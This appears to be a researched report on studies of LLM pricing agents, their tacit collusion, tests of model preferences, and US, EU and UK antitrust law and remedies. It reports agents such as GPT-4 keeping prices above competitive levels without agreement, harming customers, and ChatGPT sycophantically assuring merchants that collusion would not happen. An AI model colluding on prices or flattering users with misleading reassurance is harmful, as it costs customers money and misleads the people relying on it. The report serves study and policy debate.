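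Newer models did better on all three tasks. The researchers tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025 and fitted a straight line to the hard-level scores. The scores rose by about 41 percentage points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. These rates can't last, because the maximum is 100 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview already scored 99.6 in procurement.

Models improved most slowly at pricing, and doing well on other tasks didn't guarantee doing well at it. With only one product to price, Gemini 3 Pro Preview anticipated the changes in demand closely in 10 of 12 markets. GPT-5, the best model at scheduling, adapted far less well. Even a pricing score of 70 means losing 30% of the profit available in the second half of the run, which few businesses could afford.

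### What counts as a preference?

A litmus test is built around a conflict between two goals, such as efficiency and equality. Over 30 periods, an agent assigns tasks of different sizes to four workers, the best of whom is 19 times as productive as the worst. Pay depends only on the size of the task, while the company earns more when productive workers get the large tasks. The agent's instructions are to maximize revenue and minimize differences in total pay, with no ranking of the two goals. Equalizing pay costs the company roughly 30% of the revenue it could have earned.

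Fish and colleagues then calculate three scores. The litmus score places the agent's outcome on a scale from 0 (most equal) to 1 (most efficient). The competency score measures how well the agent achieves its goal in separate runs where it has only one of the two goals. The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus scores, so it is high when the agent makes a similar trade-off in every run.

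Some of the results show why a litmus score means little alone.

| Model | Litmus | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro looks moderately egalitarian, but it struggled even with a single goal, so its score may reflect mistakes. Claude 4.1 Opus could do the task, but every one of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, a split that its average of 0.19 doesn't show. Claude 4.5 Opus chose equality almost every time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview leaned towards efficiency, and this result is believable because the model was competent and fairly consistent. None of the other 15 models scored above 0.35.

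Some evidence suggests that these scores reflect more than the invented workplace. When a company's models favoured equality, Americans also tended to rate that company's models as leaning further towards the Democratic Party. That comparison covers only four companies, so it is suggestive at best.

The researchers also turned the pricing experiment into a litmus test, called Collusiveness versus Competitiveness. The litmus score measures how collusive the agents are, the competency score whether the model can find the best price as the only seller, and the reliability score how consistent the results are from run to run. Long experiments with several agents are expensive, so the researchers ran this one on a smaller scale and call the results preliminary. A variety of models, including Claude and Gemini models, tended to set prices above the competitive level, some more strongly than others.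 Each company's newer models were generally more consistent than its older ones. These results are evidence that the GPT-4 result wasn't peculiar to OpenAI, but they are too limited to rank the models by how collusive they are.

To interpret Lee's GPT-5 nano results, we most need the competency score. If that model can't find a good price as the only seller, we can infer little about collusion from its drift to 2.62.

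A litmus score might also depend on the exact prompt. The researchers checked this with a test of patience, in which a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The score is the annual interest rate that best fits the model's choices, and it ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers then repeated the test on six models, giving the user 36 different names. Differences between the models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the scores, and the names accounted for 0.3%, which is no more than chance would produce. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was a partial exception, as its answers differed somewhat between men's and women's names.

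That is reassuring about irrelevant details, but it doesn't conflict with the large effect of P1 and P2 on prices. A user's name gives no reason to prefer money now, whereas a reminder that undercutting sells more favours a particular strategy. The patience test also asks for a single choice, while a pricing agent gets its prompt again in each of 300 periods, along with notes and prices that the prompt has already influenced, so a small initial effect can grow. A closer parallel would be to remind the model that money received now can earn interest, which it surely knows already, and see whether it becomes less patient.

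## What does the work imply for antitrust law and AI regulation?

US law generally allows rival firms to charge high prices unless they have agreed to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price fixing, requires an agreement, or "meeting of the minds." The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment reached high prices without exchanging messages or being told to collude. If two shops got the same result with the same agents, a prosecutor could show high prices but not the agreement that Section 1 requires.

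The rule was settled law long before LLMs. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described firms that keep prices high simply by recognizing their shared interests, and called the process "not in itself unlawful". Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), gives two reasons why courts have left such firms alone. First, coordination is hard to prove. Two petrol stations that raise prices on the same morning may be following each other, or may both be paying more for fuel. Second, courts have no good remedy. They can't tell a station owner to ignore the sign across the road, and they don't want to set petrol prices themselves.

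### Merchants acting in good faith

Fish and colleagues illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case. Several merchants with no wish to collude each decide to let an LLM set their prices. A cautious merchant first asks the LLM whether this will lead to collusion. The researchers put this question to ChatGPT in March 2024 and again in October 2024, and both times it answered no, adding that price fixing is illegal in many places. Reassured by such an answer, the merchants let the LLM set their prices, which rise as they did in the experiment.

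ChatGPT's answer may be legally correct, since an agent that keeps its price high without an agreement hasn't joined a cartel. But a merchant would probably take it to mean that prices will be competitive, and the chatbot has no special knowledge of how it would behave over 300 periods of pricing. Fish and colleagues suggest that the mismatch reflects sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they want to hear. Two screenshots illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

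The wording of merchants' prompts had a large effect on GPT-4's prices, but it would be hard to regulate. The prompt that led to the highest prices only repeated that the agent should make a profit, which a law could hardly forbid. Requiring prompts to include the reminder about undercutting wouldn't reliably help either, since it didn't bring GPT-4's prices down to the competitive level.

Wording can also have unexpected effects. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as the plans of agents without that instruction. The instruction should have had the opposite effect, because it makes losses from a future price war matter less. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the model focus on it. Since nobody can reliably predict such effects from the text of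 a prompt, a regulator would have to test each phrase on each model and retest it after every update.

The researchers' policy claims have become more cautious. In the March 2024 abstract, they wrote that the findings "underscore the need for antitrust regulation regarding algorithmic pricing", and in the discussion they asked whether certain phrases in prompts should be mandatory or forbidden. The 2026 version omits that question, and its abstract mentions only challenges to "any future regulation". The researchers don't explain the change, but they don't seem to have lost confidence in their results, since the later version has more evidence, including the implantation trials and the runs with GPT-5.2.

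In these papers, Shorrer and his co-authors use "collusion" in its economic sense and raise questions for regulators without proposing a particular law. Others have drawn more specific conclusions. Garra infers that regulators may need to examine prompts and agents' written reasoning as well as prices and code, and Sethi argues that existing law covers algorithms that learn to collude.

In the 2026 version, Fish and colleagues add the worry that antitrust cases could inadvertently teach future models to collude, because LLMs learn from public text, which includes court cases and research papers about pricing agents. They call this plausible but don't test it.

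### Do people know what an AI will choose for them?

The good-faith case depends on merchants misjudging their agents. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people make this kind of mistake, though not with pricing. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States through the online research platform Prolific. Participants first made their own choices in nine problems about gambling, waiting for money, sharing with a stranger and playing simple games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average for a human user in those problems and one new one. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

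| Problem | People's own average | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens in 60 days that would match 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. On a scale from 0, where the prediction matches the human average, to 1, where it matches the model's, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. In the betting problem, people expected the AI to bet more than they did, but it bet far less.

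People also expected the AI to share their own tastes. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than another participant predicted, on average, that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Across the problems, the prediction shifted by between 0.15 and 0.49 for each unit of difference in people's own choices. The more generous participants also predicted more generosity in the problem they hadn't seen before, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. In a follow-up with 300 new participants, people projected their tastes onto other humans to a similar degree, but their average predictions were considerably more accurate.

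The researchers use a simple model to show how these errors lead people to delegate too much. The best action for a person is ω + θ, where ω depends on the facts of the problem and θ on the person's tastes. The AI chooses ω + b, where b is its bias relative to the average person. The person expects it to choose ω + r·b + ρ·θ, with r and ρ between 0 and 1. A low r means underestimating the bias, and a high ρ means imagining that the AI shares one's tastes. The loss from a wrong action is the square of the error. If the bias averages zero across problems, and B is the average of b², then

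expected loss from delegating, as the person sees it = r² × B + (1 − ρ)² × θ²

true expected loss from delegating = B + θ².

Suppose r is 0.15 and ρ is 0.4, near the middle of the experimental estimates, while B is 4 and θ is 1. The person expects to lose 0.45 by delegating but loses 5. If they would lose 1 by studying the problem and 2 by guessing, they should study it, but they delegate instead. A modest improvement in the AI can make such a person worse off, because they may start using a system they had rightly avoided, even though it is still worse than their own judgement.

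These results make the good-faith case more believable, because they show that people readily misjudge what an LLM will do on their behalf. They don't show that merchants would underestimate collusion. In a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is a little like keeping a price high, people greatly overestimated how much GPT-4o would cooperate. But the game had only one round, so retaliation couldn't matter.

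Another difference is that people in the model who delegate too much bear the loss themselves. When a merchant's agent keeps prices high, the merchant earns more at customers' expense, so the merchant has little reason to find out whether the agent is colluding.

### What does current law cover?

Recent US enforcement has focused on software that pools competitors' data. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. The company must use rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rental prices for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

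In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, compared a shared pricing system to a wheel. The software is the hub, its users are the spokes and an agreement among the users is the rim. Without that agreement, there is no price-fixing conspiracy. Glad said an LLM could serve as the hub if competitors fed it confidential data, each understanding that the data would shape the others' prices. Most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, according to Glad, so one competitor's data could influence the prices an LLM recommends to another.

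The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment had no such channel, so their high prices arose without the conduct that Glad described. Glad also warned that "The model did it" is no defence, and that prosecutors needn't prove a defendant knew the conduct was a crime. Prosecutors would still lack an agreement, because even a merchant who read the paper and deliberately chose the prompt that produced the highest prices wouldn't have agreed on anything with a rival.

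Such a merchant might be at greater risk of liability under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and doesn't always require an agreement. The FTC has sued Amazon over Project Nessie, an algorithm that allegedly raised prices where it predicted other retailers would follow. Sethi reports that the court let this claim proceed, but only because the FTC also alleged anticompetitive intent, which the good-faith merchants don't have.

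California's *AB 325* took effect in January 2026 and applies to all industries. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes its definition of a common pricing algorithm, which covers any method "used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data" to influence a price. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) explains that legislators dropped an earlier plan to target only confidential data. Two shops that give the same LLM each other's public prices might therefore fit the definition. But they break the law only if they use the algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coerce another business into adopting its prices, and the good-faith merchants do neither.

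The California law could still affect the merchants, because it makes lawsuits easier to start. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint needs only to show that a conspiracy is plausible and doesn't have to rule out independent action. A customer whose complaint met that standard might obtain the merchants' prompts and the agents' notes, but would still have to prove an agreement to win.

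New York went further, but only for residential rents. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software "performing a coordinating function". The statute treats following such advice as an unlawful agreement in itself. It targets software that coordinates competing landlords, so it would be much harder to apply to an agent that works for one landlord using public listings.

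Senator Amy Klobuchar and colleagues introduced a federal bill on algorithmic price fixing in 2024. The bill focused on algorithms that use competitors' confidential data, so it would do little about agents that use public prices.

European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it covers some informal coordination. But EU courts allow a firm to adapt intelligently to what it sees its competitors do, which is roughly what an independent pricing agent does. The UK's Competition Act has similar wording. However, the UK's competition authority can investigate an entire market and order changes without proving that any firm broke the law. This gives it a clearer way to deal with independent agents than US price-fixing laws do.

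### Could high prices without a deal count as an agreement?

Sethi argues that the two reasons for tolerating high prices that firms reach without an agreement don't apply to algorithms. Investigators can run a copy of an algorithm in a simulated market, force its rival to cut prices and see whether the algorithm retaliates, whereas they can't rerun a manager's thinking. If it does retaliate, a court can order the firm to change the algorithm without having to set prices or hide public information. Since a firm can avoid using a collusive algorithm, Sethi would treat the decision to use one as evidence of an unlawful tacit agreement.

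In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court held that competitors don't form an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Merchants who adopt LLMs separately have even less connection to each other. Sethi argues that the purpose of the law is to protect economic welfare, and that courts shouldn't insist on shared decisions or shared intent. But it is a stretch to say that merchants agreed to collude when they never dealt with each other and didn't know their agents would do so.

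Sethi's test may also work poorly on LLM agents. It worked on Q-learning programs, but GPT-4 agents barely responded to a rival's price cuts, so a court using the test might clear an agent that charges well above the competitive price. The DeepSeek agents that responded most strongly charged less than the competitive price, so the court might also condemn agents that weren't overcharging anyone.

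Another objection is that laboratory markets are too simple to justify new rules. Fish and colleagues concede that their market leaves out many real-world complexities and that they studied only one time horizon. Real sellers may have thousands of products and face changing costs and new competitors. Even in the laboratory, adding sellers sometimes lowered prices.

Sethi cites some evidence from real markets, though not about LLMs: a study of German petrol stations linked AI pricing software to higher prices. Fish and colleagues also point out that using identical agents is less artificial than it looks, because OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT already offers some for pricing, and competing sellers could pick the same one. The simplicity of the experiments is a good reason not to ban LLM pricing, but a much weaker reason not to test the agents, since regulators would learn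 from testing whether the results carry over.

### Which remedies might work?

Garra tried three ways of lowering prices with DeepSeek-V3.1, running each one seven times with each of the original prompts. The first added a line to the prompt warning that the market was being monitored. The second reduced the profit shown to the agents when they charged too much. The third added another seller that set its prices at random around the two-firm competitive level.

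| Condition | Average price, P1 / P2 | Competitive price | Runs above it, P1 / P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 / 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 / 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 / 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 / 4 of 7 |
| Reduced profit | 1.51 / 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 / 2 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 / 1.29 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 / 0 of 7 |

The warning, only a sentence or two long, more than halved the P1 overcharge, but prices in nearly all P1 runs stayed above the competitive level. P2 prices rose slightly, perhaps by chance. Garra calls the results exploratory, and with so few runs, only the larger differences deserve much confidence.

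The profit penalty worked better. In each period, the software reduced a firm's profit by the probability of detection multiplied by the firm's accumulated overcharge. Both grew when prices stayed high. The agents weren't told the formula and saw only that high prices earned less. Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had worked out what was happening.

Copying this outside the laboratory would be difficult. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly, but a real regulator would have to estimate it for every product and might punish a seller for raising prices to cover higher costs. That comes close to the price regulation that courts have always wanted to avoid. Firms would also pay such damages only if they had broken a law, and the law against collusion requires an agreement, which is missing here.

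Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but it would be hard to turn into a policy. The seller brought ordinary competition as well as unpredictability, and a regulator can't easily supply a firm that doesn't care about profit. The agents also ended up charging less than the new competitive price, which suggests they were pricing badly.

Sethi suggests limiting what an algorithm can remember about its rivals' past prices. The idea has some support, since LLM agents charged less in small experiments that hid the rival's prices. But an LLM agent with internet access could look up those prices, and many firms have legitimate reasons to follow them.

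Testing agents before use is more practical. All of Garra's experiments together cost about $100, and the collusion test in EconEvals offers a starting point. But a single test can't clear a model permanently, because its prices depend on the prompt and on which models its rivals use. A useful test would run the firm's own agent, with its actual prompt, against several likely rivals, and be repeated when the model changes.

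Regulators could also audit agents already in use. Glad noted that every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log, which for agents like these would include their written plans. But searching the logs for mentions of price wars could mislead regulators, because in Lee's experiment those mentions were most common among agents that competed fairly hard.

Price data may be a better place to start. For shared pricing services, Sethi recommends a test by the economist Joseph Harrington, which checks whether subscribers' prices rise as more of the market subscribes, after accounting for costs and demand. Regulators could try the same check on LLM agents, and they would not need access to the models or an estimate of the competitive price. But they would need to know which sellers use the agents, and New York's disclosure law covers only individual prices based on personal data, according to Foley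 & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025).
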